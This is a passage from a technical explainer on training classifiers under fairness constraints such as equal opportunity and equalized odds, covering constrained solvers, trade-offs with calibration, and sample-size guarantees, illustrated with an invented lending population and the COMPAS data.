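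- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem on several batches of random size to choose the direction of each step.

The table shows average results on test data over ten runs. The last column shows an index that combines the groups' differences in true positive and false positive rates, followed by the index's standard deviation.

| Method | Error rate | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|
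| Ordinary training | 20.9% | 0.155 ± 0.015 |
| fairret penalty | 21.1% | 0.141 ± 0.028 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.168 ± 0.036 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.108 ± 0.018 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.123 ± 0.059 |
| ALM | 24.4% | 0.114 ± 0.014 |

SSL-ALM gave the best compromise, reducing the difference in rates by about 30% while adding 1.4 percentage points of error. Stochastic Ghost varied so much between runs that a single run could easily end up worse than ordinary training. According to Kliachkin and colleagues, the switching method satisfied the constraint better than any other method, yet its difference in rates was slightly larger than with no constraint. They later attributed its poor fairness to settings that favoured the loss over the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with how well it satisfied the constraint. A likelier reason is that the constraint applied to the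 average loss over everyone in a group, and equal average losses do not imply equal true positive rates. The benchmark is therefore a much better test of how well solvers enforce a constraint than of how well they enforce equal opportunity.

A second experiment used data from Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Ordinary training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Three constrained solvers and a well-tuned penalty all did about equally well on the training data, but the penalised model eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. The penalty also took considerable preliminary work because the results were sensitive to its weight. The constrained solvers, especially SSL-ALM, were less sensitive to their settings.

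Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for this setting, where the loss and constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and known only from samples. The PyTorch package *humancompatible.train* (2025) has since implemented several solvers that had previously only been described in papers. *Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) proves convergence for non-convex constraints on expected values, but only to points that satisfy the standard conditions for a local optimum. Its fairness experiment requires a target group's average predicted probability to reach a set fraction of the population's average. This is a softened limit on selection rates and does not constrain error rates.

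## Extending the constraint to equalized odds

Equal opportunity places no limit on false positives. In the invented population, the best classifier that satisfies it exactly accepts 72% of the positives in each group, but its false positive rate is 0.08 in group A and 0.303 in group B. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match. The same training methods work with a second constraint of the same form. The extra loss of accuracy depends heavily on the tolerance and on whether the classifier may use group membership.

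### When false positives matter

The false positive rates differ because the features predict repayment less well in group B. To reach a true positive rate of 0.72 in that group, the lender must accept 270 people who each have a 40% chance of repaying, and 162 of them default. Equal opportunity would even permit a lender who knew nothing about group B to accept 72% of its members at random, which would give the group true and false positive rates of 0.72.

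Whether this is a problem depends on how a positive prediction affects people. An undeserved scholarship does not harm the student, but a loan can harm a borrower who defaults. If "positive" means that a defendant will reoffend, as with COMPAS, equal opportunity requires a court to flag the same share of future reoffenders in each group, but does not limit how many defendants it flags who would not reoffend. A developer who cares only about these false positives can limit the gap in false positive rates alone, which is equivalent to swapping the two labels and applying equal opportunity. Equalized odds suits cases where both kinds of error matter.

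### Adding the constraint to training

The definition that Donini and colleagues use for equal opportunity compares the groups' expected losses on positives. The extension takes one more line, which compares their expected losses on negatives:

$$\left|L^{-}_{A}(f) - L^{-}_{B}(f)\right| \le \varepsilon, \qquad L^{-}_{g}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid Y=0, G=g\right].$$

Under 0-1 loss, $L^{-}_{g}$ is the false positive rate. With the linear loss, the new constraint limits the difference between the mean scores of the two groups' negatives. At a tolerance of zero, the weight vector must be orthogonal to the difference between the groups' average negatives as well as the difference between their average positives. If a linear model has only two features, such as income and savings, its weight vector must be zero unless these two differences are parallel. With $k$ groups, the constraints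 can remove up to $2(k-1)$ dimensions from the space of allowed weight vectors.

The same reduction to weighted training handles equalized odds, with more constraints. Agarwal and colleagues write equalized odds as one equation for each group and label, which sets the acceptance rate among group members with that label equal to the rate among everyone with that label. Two groups give four equations, or eight inequalities, compared with four inequalities for equal opportunity. If nothing else changes, the bound on the number of training rounds grows by about a third.

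The weight $w_g$ on missing a positive from group $g$ keeps its formula from equal opportunity. Negatives, which all had weight 1 there, now get weights of their own. Let $p_{g,0}$ be the share of training examples that are negative members of group $g$, $p_{*,0}$ the share that are negative in any group, and $\lambda_{g,0}$ the net price on the group's false positive rate. Wrongly accepting a negative from group $g$ then has weight

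$$v_g = 1 + \frac{\lambda_{g,0}}{p_{g,0}} - \frac{\sum_{g'}\lambda_{g',0}}{p_{*,0}}.$$

The signs in $v_g$ are the reverse of those in $w_g$ because accepting a negative is a mistake. Given each person's probability $p$ of being positive, a group-aware classifier accepts when $p\,w_g \ge (1-p)\,v_g$. If both weights are positive, the cut-off for $p$ is $v_g/(v_g+w_g)$.

Equalized odds makes a grid search for a single deterministic model much slower. With two groups, the weights on group A's positives and negatives determine those on group B's, so the grid has two dimensions. At 20 values per dimension, the search takes 400 training runs instead of 20. With four groups, the grid has six dimensions and would need 64 million runs.

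### The geometry of achievable rates

Hardt and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy under equalized odds with a diagram, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A classifier gives each group one point. Lowering a group's cut-off moves its point up and to the right along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Choosing at random between two cut-offs can reach any point on the straight line between their points, so each group's achievable points form a convex region.

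In the invented population, the upper edge of each region is a chain of straight lines with these corners:

| Cells accepted | Group A (false positive rate, true positive rate) | Group B (false positive rate, true positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Top | 0.08, 0.72 | 0.033, 0.45 |
| Top and middle | 0.24, 0.96 | 0.433, 0.85 |
| All | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Equal opportunity requires the groups' points to have the same true positive rate, but each point can still lie on the edge of its own region. Exact equalized odds requires the points to coincide, which is possible only where the regions overlap. The upper edge of the overlap follows the lower of the two curves. Starting from the origin, the lower curve is group A's first line, where the true positive rate is 9 times the false positive rate. Group B's second line, where the true positive rate is the false positive rate plus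 0.417, crosses it at a false positive rate of 0.052 and a true positive rate of 0.469.

The crossing also gives the fewest errors. Before it, raising the rates removes more missed positives than it adds false positives. Beyond it, both rates rise by the same amount, and because the population has 1,100 negatives but only 900 positives, total errors increase.

| Exact requirement | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Error rate |
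|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.033 | 19.0% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.303 | 23.7% |
| Equalized odds | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 26.8% |

Compared with the unconstrained classifier, equalized odds halves group A's true positive rate and barely changes group B's. The lender turns away about 246 people in group A who would have repaid and accepts about eight more in group B who will repay. Errors rise from 140 to 292 in group A and from 240 to 244 in group B.

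Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, found the same pattern in real data. On ten random splits each of the Adult, COMPAS and Californian census datasets, they looked for the most informative decisions under exact equalized odds, measured by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict kept the highest value that any cut-off rule on the score could give it, so the whole loss fell on the other group. In the invented population, group B likewise keeps its best value of 0.417, while group A falls from 0.72 to 0.417.

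Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the worst-predicted group sets the limit, so the decision-maker gains from predicting that group better. Suppose new data split group B's middle cell into 200 people with a 70% chance of repaying and 200 with a 10% chance. Without a constraint, the lowest error rate falls by 4 points, from 19.0% to 15.0%. Under exact equalized odds, it falls by more than 10 points, from 26.8% to 16.3%, and the true positive rate rises to 0.80 in both groups. Equal opportunity also creates this incentive, since the same data lower its error rate from 23.7% to 16.3%. The incentive helps only if better data exist and the lender can afford them.

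Exact equalized odds usually also requires randomisation. Under equal opportunity, a developer can give each group its own fixed cut-off when scores vary continuously. Under equalized odds, fixed cut-offs work only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and the curves may meet only where the classifier accepts nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues therefore use two cut-offs for a group whose curve is too high. The classifier rejects people below the lower cut-off, accepts people above the higher one, and decides at random for those in between.

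The regions are smaller for a developer who has only a finished model's yes-or-no decisions, not its scores. The upper edge of group A's region then has a single corner at (0.24, 0.96), and group B's has one at (0.033, 0.45). The best point shared by both regions gives an error rate of 29.3%, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than with the scores in this population.

### How to set the tolerance

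A tolerance lets the two points move apart. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, use one shared tolerance and apply it to the larger of the two gaps. In the diagram, the groups' points must fit into a square whose sides equal the tolerance. The lowest error rates for a group-aware lender are:

| Tolerance | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
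| 0 | 23.7% | 26.8% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 24.9% |
| 0.10 | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| 0.15 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

When the tolerance is near zero, each additional percentage point lowers the error rate by 0.375 points under equalized odds and by 0.1 points under equal opportunity. At tolerances of 0.112 or more, the limit on the false-positive-rate gap has no effect, because the best classifier under equal opportunity already meets it. Most of the extra error under equalized odds in this population therefore comes from requiring exact or nearly exact equality.

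Separate tolerances let a developer treat the two errors differently, and each constraint's multiplier measures how much accuracy rises per unit as its tolerance is loosened. At exact equality, the multipliers are 0.2375 for the true positive gap and 0.1375 for the false positive gap, which add up to the slope of 0.375. With these multipliers, a missed positive has a weight of 0.05 in group A and 2.19 in group B, and a wrongly accepted negative has a weight of 0.45 in group A and 1.46 in group B. The resulting cut-offs are 0.9 for group A and 0.4 for group B, which fall exactly at the two cells in which the lender draws lots.

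A limit on the average of the two gaps is weaker than the same limit on the larger one. If the average can be at most 0.10, the most accurate classifier uses the whole allowance on the true positive gap, because reducing that gap raises the error rate more. The true positive gap is then 0.20, the false positive gap is zero, and the error rate is 22.0%. It is safer to limit and publish the larger gap, because a reader who sees only the average of 0.10 cannot know that one group's positives are 20 percentage points less likely to get a loan.

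### A lower bound on the error

Matsui Smola and Smola prove a lower bound on the error rate of any classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of positives in the two groups, $\pi$ the share in the whole population, and $t$ and $f$ the common true and false positive rates. Group $g$'s acceptance rate is

$$\pi_g t + (1-\pi_g) f = f + \pi_g (t-f),$$

so the acceptance rates of the two groups differ by $\Delta = |\pi_A - \pi_B|\cdot|t-f|$. The error rate is $\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)f$, which is at least $\min(\pi, 1-\pi)\,(1-|t-f|)$. Substituting for $|t-f|$ gives

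$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \min(\pi, 1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{|\pi_A - \pi_B|}\right).$$

In the invented population, the equalized-odds classifier accepts 26.0% of group A and 21.9% of group B. These acceptance rates differ by 0.0417 and the groups' shares of positives differ by 0.10, a ratio of 0.417. The lower bound on the error rate is therefore $0.45 \times (1 - 0.417)$, or 26.25%, and the actual error rate is 26.8%. When positives are a minority, the bound is exact for a classifier with no false positives.

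The bound depends on the finished classifier's acceptance rates, so a developer cannot use it to predict how much accuracy will be lost under equalized odds. It is more useful when a second rule limits those rates. If the lender also had to keep the groups' acceptance rates within two percentage points of each other, the error rate would be at least 36%. If the rates had to be equal, as demographic parity requires, the error rate would be at least 45%, the same as if the lender rejected everybody. Equalized odds and demographic parity together therefore rule out every useful classifier when the groups' shares of positives differ.

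### Noise in one group

Only a group-aware classifier can use the overlap of the two regions. A group-blind classifier must apply the same rule to both groups, so it cannot choose a point for each group separately. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example in which this restriction removes all the value of the data.

In a simple example, two groups are equally large, half the people in each have a positive label, and the decision-maker sees only a yes-or-no signal of the label. In the first version, the signal is wrong for 10% of people in both groups. In the second, it is always right for group A and wrong for 20% of group B. The best unconstrained rule follows the signal in both versions and has an overall error rate of 10%.

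With noise in both groups, following the signal also satisfies equalized odds. With noise only in group B, suppose the rule accepts with probability $r_1$ after a "yes" and $r_0$ after a "no". It accepts group A's positives with probability $r_1$ and group B's with probability $0.8r_1 + 0.2r_0$. These are equal only if

$$0.2\,(r_1 - r_0) = 0,$$

which means that the decision ignores the signal. The error rate is then 50%, no better than chance. van Rooyen proves the result for any error rate strictly between zero and one half, so even a tiny amount of noise is enough if it affects only one group.

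The example shows a problem with requiring exact equality from group-blind classifiers more than with equalized odds itself. The equation above uses only the positives, so equal opportunity would have the same effect. A group-aware rule could add noise to group A's signal until it matched group B's, which would give an error rate of 20%. For a group-blind rule, each percentage point of tolerance lowers the error rate by two points, to 40% at a tolerance of 0.05 and back to 10% at 0.20.

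Equalized odds can cause this collapse where equal opportunity does not. The group-blind lender in the invented population, who can distinguish only three kinds of applicant, has an error rate of 32.8% under exact equal opportunity. Equalized odds adds a second equation, and the lender can satisfy both only by accepting every kind of applicant with the same probability, which raises the error rate to 45%. A tolerance of 0.10 on both gaps reduces it to 29.4%. Richer features leave more ways to satisfy both equations, but when a group-blind classifier has few features, exact equalized odds is likely to greatly reduce its accuracy.

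### Several groups and several classes

With more than two groups, the overlap contains only the points that every group can reach, so adding a group either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. Cruz and Hardt compare every pair of groups, which for four groups means six pairs and, with two error rates per pair, 12 gaps. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate, which gives eight gaps. The difference in the number of gaps grows with the number of groups, but comparing with the overall rate limits the gap between any two groups less tightly.

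Some tasks have more than two possible labels, as when a hospital sorts patients into urgent, routine and healthy. For such tasks, *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines equal opportunity as equal rates of correct prediction across groups for every class. Equalized odds also requires the mistakes to match, so that for each true class, every group has the same chance of each prediction. In the hospital, a model might recognise 80% of urgent cases in both groups but label the rest routine in one group and healthy in the other. Equal opportunity would allow this, although the second group's missed urgent patients would be sent home.

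The number of constraints grows with the square of the number of classes. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) uses $2 \times \text{groups} \times \text{classes}^2$ inequalities, which is 200 for four groups and five classes. It allows a separate tolerance for each group and true class, so a developer can set a looser limit where there are few examples.

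The best classifier still computes a score for each class from the estimated class probabilities and the multipliers, then picks the class with the highest score, randomising if there is a tie. With two classes, this reduces to a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues also extend the reduction to several classes, training a network on a weighted loss and updating the multipliers between rounds. They avoid negative weights by adding the same constant to the weight of every possible prediction, which leaves the best prediction unchanged. When they also adjusted the trained model's outputs, the combination mostly performed between the two methods used separately.

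Outcomes and group characteristics can also be numbers, such as income or age. Oneto and Chiappa describe a version of the constraint that divides both into ranges and compares losses across groups within each outcome range. The developer chooses the ranges. If they are too wide, a model could treat people aged 50 and 64 very differently without violating the constraint, because both ages fall in the same group.

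### The conflict with calibration

A calibrated score and equalized odds are incompatible when the groups' shares of positives differ, unless the score is perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016, and Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 is calibrated in each group, so that its average in group $g$ equals the group's share of positives $\pi_g$. Suppose also that positives have the same average score $s_1$ in both groups, and negatives the same average $s_0$. Then

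$$\pi_A = s_0 + \pi_A(s_1 - s_0), \qquad \pi_B = s_0 + \pi_B(s_1 - s_0).$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\pi_A - \pi_B = (\pi_A - \pi_B)(s_1 - s_0)$. If the shares differ, $s_1 - s_0$ must be 1, which is possible only if every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

The theorem explains how both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right about the numbers. ProPublica showed that the false positive rates of black and white defendants differed. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended equally often in both groups. In the version of the data that Matsui Smola and Smola used, the groups' reoffending rates differ by 13 percentage points, so no imperfect score could have satisfied both standards.

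With yes-or-no decisions, equalized odds can conflict with equal repayment rates among accepted applicants. Under exact equalized odds in the invented population, 90% of accepted applicants in group A repay, compared with 86% in group B. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when the groups' shares of positives differ, a classifier with equal error rates cannot also make these repayment rates equal, unless it has no true positives or no false positives.

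The severity of the conflict depends on the size of that difference. For a calibrated score, Matsui Smola and Smola show that the groups' average scores must differ, among positives or among negatives, by at least $|\pi_A - \pi_B|$ times the score's average absolute error in either group. In the invented population, the difference must be at least 0.033. The actual difference among positives is 0.21, and much of it comes from features that predict repayment less well in group B. Better data could reduce that part while keeping the score calibrated.

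A developer can also keep a calibrated score and make decisions that satisfy equalized odds without contradicting the theorem. The lender in the invented population does so by applying group-specific, partly random cut-offs to accurate probabilities. The conflict then appears in the decisions, because the lender accepts some people in group B with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses some in group A with a 90% chance.

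## From the training sample to the population

The lender in the invented population knows the true chance of repayment in every cell. A real developer has only a sample, and training limits the gap in that sample. The gap among new applicants can be larger for two reasons. Rates measured on a sample vary by chance, even for a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Training also searches through many classifiers for an accurate one that meets the limit on the sample, and some meet it only by luck.

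### Exact equality on a sample

A classifier often cannot achieve exactly equal error rates across groups, even on the training data. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two positives in one group and three in the other. The first group's true positive rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second group's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The rates match only if the classifier accepts all five positives or none. If the groups also have two and three negatives, respectively, a useful classifier can satisfy equalized odds on the sample only by making no mistakes.

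The same thing happens whenever the two numbers of positives have no common factor, as with 100 and 101. It hardly matters in samples of that size, because rates of 72/100 and 73/101 differ by only 0.003 and a tiny tolerance is enough. The larger problem is that equal rates in the sample would not establish that the rates are equal in the population.

### How many positives a tolerance requires

Suppose a classifier accepts 72% of the positives in both groups of a population, so the true gap is zero. The table shows what a developer would measure on fresh samples. The measured value lies within the stated margin of the true value in 95% of samples.

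| Positives per group | Margin for one group's rate | Margin for the gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.088 | ±0.124 | 0.051 |
| 400 | ±0.044 | ±0.062 | 0.025 |
| 1,600 | ±0.022 | ±0.031 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | ±0.009 | ±0.012 | 0.005 |

With 100 positives per group, the margin of error for a single rate is wider than a tolerance of 0.05. Even when there is no true gap, the measured gap exceeds 0.05 in about 43% of samples. Reducing the margin of error for the gap to 0.05 requires about 620 positives per group. If a group makes up 5% of the population and a fifth of its members are positive, the developer needs a sample of about 62,000 people to get 620 positives from that group.

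Woodworth and colleagues prove a general version for equalized odds. Their test reports a violation when the larger of the two measured gaps exceeds $\alpha/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it correctly tells a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least $\alpha$ if the sample size satisfies

$$n > \frac{16 \ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2\, P_{\min}},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. For groups A and B, with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 52,000 people. The usual normal approximation gives about 2,800 for the true positive rates alone, so the formula greatly overstates the number needed. It is more useful for showing how that number grows. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the sample, and halving the rarest combination's share doubles it.

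Woodworth and colleagues reject measuring the gap in shares of the whole population, although this would avoid the dependence on rare groups. If group B's positives made up 0.5% of the population, rejecting every one of them would change such a measure by at most 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. Measuring rates within each group gives the developer a reason to collect more data on small groups.

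### Guarantees for a whole family of models

These margins apply to a classifier that the developer chose without looking at the sample. A guarantee for a trained classifier has to account for the use of the sample to choose it. The usual way is to find a number $D(n)$ such that, with high probability, the average loss on $n$ examples is within $D(n)$ of the expected loss for every model in the family at once. For many families, including kernel machines with bounded weights, $D(n)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

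Donini and colleagues use this number to choose the training tolerance. If the developer wants a population gap of at most $\varepsilon$ and the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ positives, training uses the looser limit

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon + D(n_A) + D(n_B).$$

Their Theorem 1 then gives two guarantees that hold together with high probability. The trained model's risk is at most $2D(n)$ above that of the best model in the family with a population gap of at most $\varepsilon$. Its own population gap is at most

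$$\varepsilon + 2D(n_A) + 2D(n_B).$$

The best fair model still meets the looser limit $\hat\varepsilon$ because its gap on the sample can exceed its population gap by at most $D(n_A) + D(n_B)$. The trained model therefore has a training loss no higher than the best fair model's. Each model's training loss differs from its expected loss by at most $D(n)$, so the trained model's expected loss exceeds the best fair model's by at most $2D(n)$. The bound on the trained model's population gap includes the allowance $D(n_A) + D(n_B)$ twice, because the looser limit lets the sample gap grow by that amount and the population gap can exceed the sample gap by the same amount.

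The result can be very loose. For a family of 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 positives in each group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives $D = 0.025$ at an overall confidence of 95%. A developer who wanted a gap of at most 0.05 would train with a tolerance of 0.10 and could guarantee only that the gap is at most 0.15. With 1,000 positives in each group, that limit would be 0.36. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and with a linear loss it limits only the gap in mean scores.

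Agarwal and colleagues prove similar guarantees for the reductions algorithm, whose constraints use the true error rates. For equal opportunity and most families of models, they loosen the limit on group $g$ by

$$C'\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_g}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_*}}\right),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of positives in the group and $n_*$ the number in all groups. The constant $C'$ grows with the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its models can fit random labels. Even for the simplest family it is about 3.7 at 95% confidence, so with two groups of 1,000 positives the developer would loosen the limit by 0.20. Agarwal and colleagues did not follow the formula in their own experiments, where they tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1.

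Their Theorem 2 separates sampling error from the error that remains because the algorithm caps the multipliers and stops early. Theorem 3 shows how to choose the cap and the stopping rule so that both kinds of error shrink at the same rate. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with the square of the sample size, so ten times as much data could require a hundred times as many rounds. The bound on overall error depends on the size of the whole sample, but the bound on a group's true positive rate depends on the number of positives in that group, and the bound on its false positive rate depends on the number of negatives. If a group has few of either, the bound on the corresponding gap can be too loose to be useful even when the dataset is large enough to give a tight bound on overall error.

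### Complex models and the two-step remedy

Both sets of guarantees weaken as the family of models grows. Suppose each of 1,000 classifiers wrongly rejects a different 5% of group B's positives. In a sample with 100 positives from group B, each classifier has a 0.6% chance of wrongly rejecting none of them. About six of the 1,000 will appear to make no errors on group B's positives, and training may choose one of these six if it is slightly more accurate elsewhere.

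Woodworth and colleagues prove that such failures can occur under equalized odds. They construct a population and a family of $M$ classifiers for which constrained training produces, with probability at least one half, a population gap of at least

$$\frac{3\ln\left((M-1)/5\right)}{4\,n\,P_{\min}}.$$

If the rarest combination of group and label is expected to have 100 examples, this gap is 0.04 for a family of about 1,000 classifiers and 0.09 for one of a million. It shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the upper bounds, which shrink with $1/\sqrt{n}$. The construction therefore proves that complexity can increase the gap, but not that the gap is as large as the upper bounds allow.

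One remedy is to split the data in half. The developer trains a classifier on the first half with a limit on both error-rate gaps, then uses the second half to correct its decisions. The correction has only four parameters: the probabilities of accepting someone after a "yes" and after a "no" in each group. Suppose the trained classifier's true positive rates on the second half are 0.74 in group A and 0.62 in group B. Under equal opportunity, the developer could equalise them by overturning about 16% of the acceptances in group A at random. Correction alone would not be enough, because a model trained without the limit may discard information that a fair classifier needs.

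To come within $\eta$ of the lowest error rate of any classifier in the family that satisfies equalized odds, with gaps of at most $\alpha$, the two-step method needs a sample proportional to

$$\frac{1}{P_{\min}}\left(\frac{V}{\eta^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with an intercept and 50 features, $V$ is 51. A richer family increases only the first term. The second term grows at the same rate as the sample size needed just to detect a gap of size $\alpha$, so no method could improve on it by more than a constant factor.

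The correction does not remove sampling error, so with 100 positives per group in the second half, the remaining gap could be about 0.12. The method also needs group membership at decision time, and its first step requires minimizing 0-1 loss, which is computationally intractable for almost any interesting family of classifiers. But the correction uses only decisions, groups and labels, so a developer can repeat it as new outcomes arrive without retraining the model.

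### Separate data for the multipliers

The two-step remedy relies on a special property of equalized odds, namely that a few random changes can repair any classifier. Cotter and colleagues extend the use of two datasets to other constraints on rates, fitting the model's parameters on one dataset and adjusting the Lagrange multipliers on the other.

This leaves much less room to overfit the second dataset. For any fixed set of multipliers, the first dataset alone determines the model, so the second is in effect used only to choose the multipliers. With $m$ constraints, there are about $m$ numbers to choose, so the bound on how much more the model can violate the constraints on new data grows with the square root of $m$ and does not depend on the model's complexity. One version of the proof assumes a solver that nearly minimizes any weighted objective, and the other assumes strongly convex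 losses. Neither assumption is realistic for neural networks, so the method is a heuristic for them.

Cotter and colleagues tested it on COMPAS data with a neural network that was deliberately too complex for the task. The constraint limited the true positive rates of black people, white people, women and men to at most 5% above the overall rate. The table gives averages over 100 random splits, and a negative number means the rates were below the limit.

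| Method | Excess over the limit, training | Excess over the limit, test | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.004 | 0.046 | 35.3% |
| One dataset | −0.005 | 0.038 | 35.3% |
| Two datasets | −0.003 | 0.004 | 37.8% |

The unconstrained network almost met the limit on its training data because it had partly memorised the answers. Its error rate was 21.6% on that data and 35.3% on new cases. The constraint therefore had almost nothing to correct during ordinary training. Using two datasets nearly removed the violation on new cases but raised the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, at least partly because the network had half as many examples to learn from.

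The method also reduced violations of other constraints on the Adult data and on Communities and Crime. It made no real difference on a Google dataset of business listings with about twenty constraints. In simulations, it helped most with the largest networks, so a developer with a simple linear model may do better without splitting the data.

### Loosening or tightening the training tolerance

Donini, Agarwal, Woodworth and their colleagues all train with a looser limit than the one they want in the population. A lender who must meet a legal limit has reason to train with a tighter one. For example, if the legal limit is 0.10 and each group has 620 positives, the margin for the gap is about 0.05, so the lender could train with a limit of about 0.05.

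With a training tolerance of 0.15, a model whose true gap is 0.10 meets the tolerance in about 97.5% of samples, so training rarely excludes the best fair model. But the selected model may have a true gap of 0.20. With a training tolerance of 0.05, the selected model probably has a true gap below 0.10, but a model with a true gap of exactly 0.10 exceeds the tolerance in about 97.5% of samples. In the invented population, tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by half a percentage point.

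A theorem about finding the best fair model requires the looser limit, because training cannot find a model that the limit excludes. A developer making a promise to a regulator needs the tighter limit. Theorems that use the looser limit also bound the population gap, but the bound is always above $\varepsilon$, so they never guarantee the gap that the developer asked for.

A developer can calibrate the tighter limit to the data instead of using a worst-case bound. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the groups' true positive rates on held-out data, then for about 95% confidence the measured gap should be at most

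$$\varepsilon - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{t_A(1-t_A)}{n_A} + \frac{t_B(1-t_B)}{n_B}}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.10 and rates near 0.72, this calibrated limit is 0.074 with 1,600 positives per group and 0.048 with 400. With 100 it is below zero, so even a measured gap of zero would not pass. The formula treats the classifier as fixed, so if the developer tries many classifiers on the same held-out data and keeps the one that passes, the confidence is lower than 95%.

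### Cut-offs with a high-probability guarantee

In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the tighter limit when choosing cut-offs. Neyman-Pearson classification minimizes the false negative rate subject to a ceiling on the false positive rate, and they add a limit on the equal-opportunity gap. Their method suits a lender who worries more about defaults than about lost customers.

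In the example, the two groups are equally large and half of each group is positive. A single score averages 4 for positives and 0 for negatives in both groups, but varies three times as much in the second group. The table shows the best classifier under each set of limits.

| Limits | Cut-offs | False positive rate | False negative rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 and 2.00 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.230 |
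| False positive rate of 10% | 2.56 and 2.56 | 10.0% | 19.5% | 0.241 |
| Also a gap of 0.10 | 3.20 and 2.53 | 10.0% | 26.2% | 0.100 |

The ceiling on false positives slightly widened the gap. The limit on the gap then worked almost entirely by raising the cut-off for the first group, whose positives had been easier to recognise.

With real data, Fan and colleagues require each limit to hold in the population with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They train a scoring model on half the data and sort the scores of the other half within each group and label. If scores vary continuously, the share of a population that lies below the $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores has a known distribution that doesn't depend on how the scores themselves are distributed, so the developer can calculate how strict a cut-off has to be. To keep the false positive rate at or below 10% with 95% confidence, a developer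 with 100 held-out negatives has to set the cut-off at the 96th lowest score. The classifier then accepts only 4% of those negatives, although the limit is 10%.

The algorithm finds such a cut-off for each group and then considers only higher ones. Among the pairs that keep the gap within the tolerance with the required probability, it picks the one that rejects the fewest held-out positives. It calculates that probability with a normal approximation, so the guarantee on the gap is exact only in the limit of large samples. Fan and colleagues note that a 2023 method by Li and colleagues also uses sorted scores but needs stricter conditions and does not limit false positives.

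A small sample can make the guarantee nearly useless, because only pairs that reject almost everyone meet it. With 100 held-out positives in each group, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the qualifying pairs accept only about 3% of positives. Two rates this close to zero cannot differ by much, so even a small sample can confirm that the gap is within the tolerance.

### Training on the guarantee itself

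Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, train a model by jointly minimizing bounds on its population gap and its risk. PAC-Bayesian theory concerns randomised classifiers. The developer chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over models before seeing the data, and training changes it to $\rho$. The bounds depend on how far training moved the distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, instead of on the size of the whole family of models.

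For equal opportunity, a version that Oneto and co-workers proved earlier states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{population gap} \;\le\; \text{sample gap} + \sum_{g \in \{A,B\}} \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(4\sqrt{n_g}/\delta)}{2n_g}}.$$

At 95% confidence and a divergence of 5, the sum is 0.16 with 1,000 positives in each group and 0.05 with 10,000. If training did not change the distribution, the sum would still be 0.13 with 1,000 positives in each group. Bastian and colleagues replace the square roots with a tighter bound, which helps most when the error rates are close to 0 or 1.

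Bastian and colleagues also point out a weakness of guarantees for randomised classifiers. Suppose one model accepts only group A's positives, another accepts only group B's, and a coin toss chooses between them. Both groups have a true positive rate of one half, so the mixture has no gap, although each model has the largest gap possible. A lender who tossed the coin once and used the same model for a year would lend to only one group. They therefore derive a second bound for a deterministic majority vote.

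In tests of demographic parity on four public datasets, the bounds were close to the results on new data, except for the deterministic vote on a medical survey with many features. On several datasets, the deterministic vote had a lower error rate than the randomised classifier but a larger difference in acceptance rates. For equalized odds, the bounds limit only the average of the two gaps, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives, which is weaker than a bound on the larger gap.

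### Auditing against a tolerance

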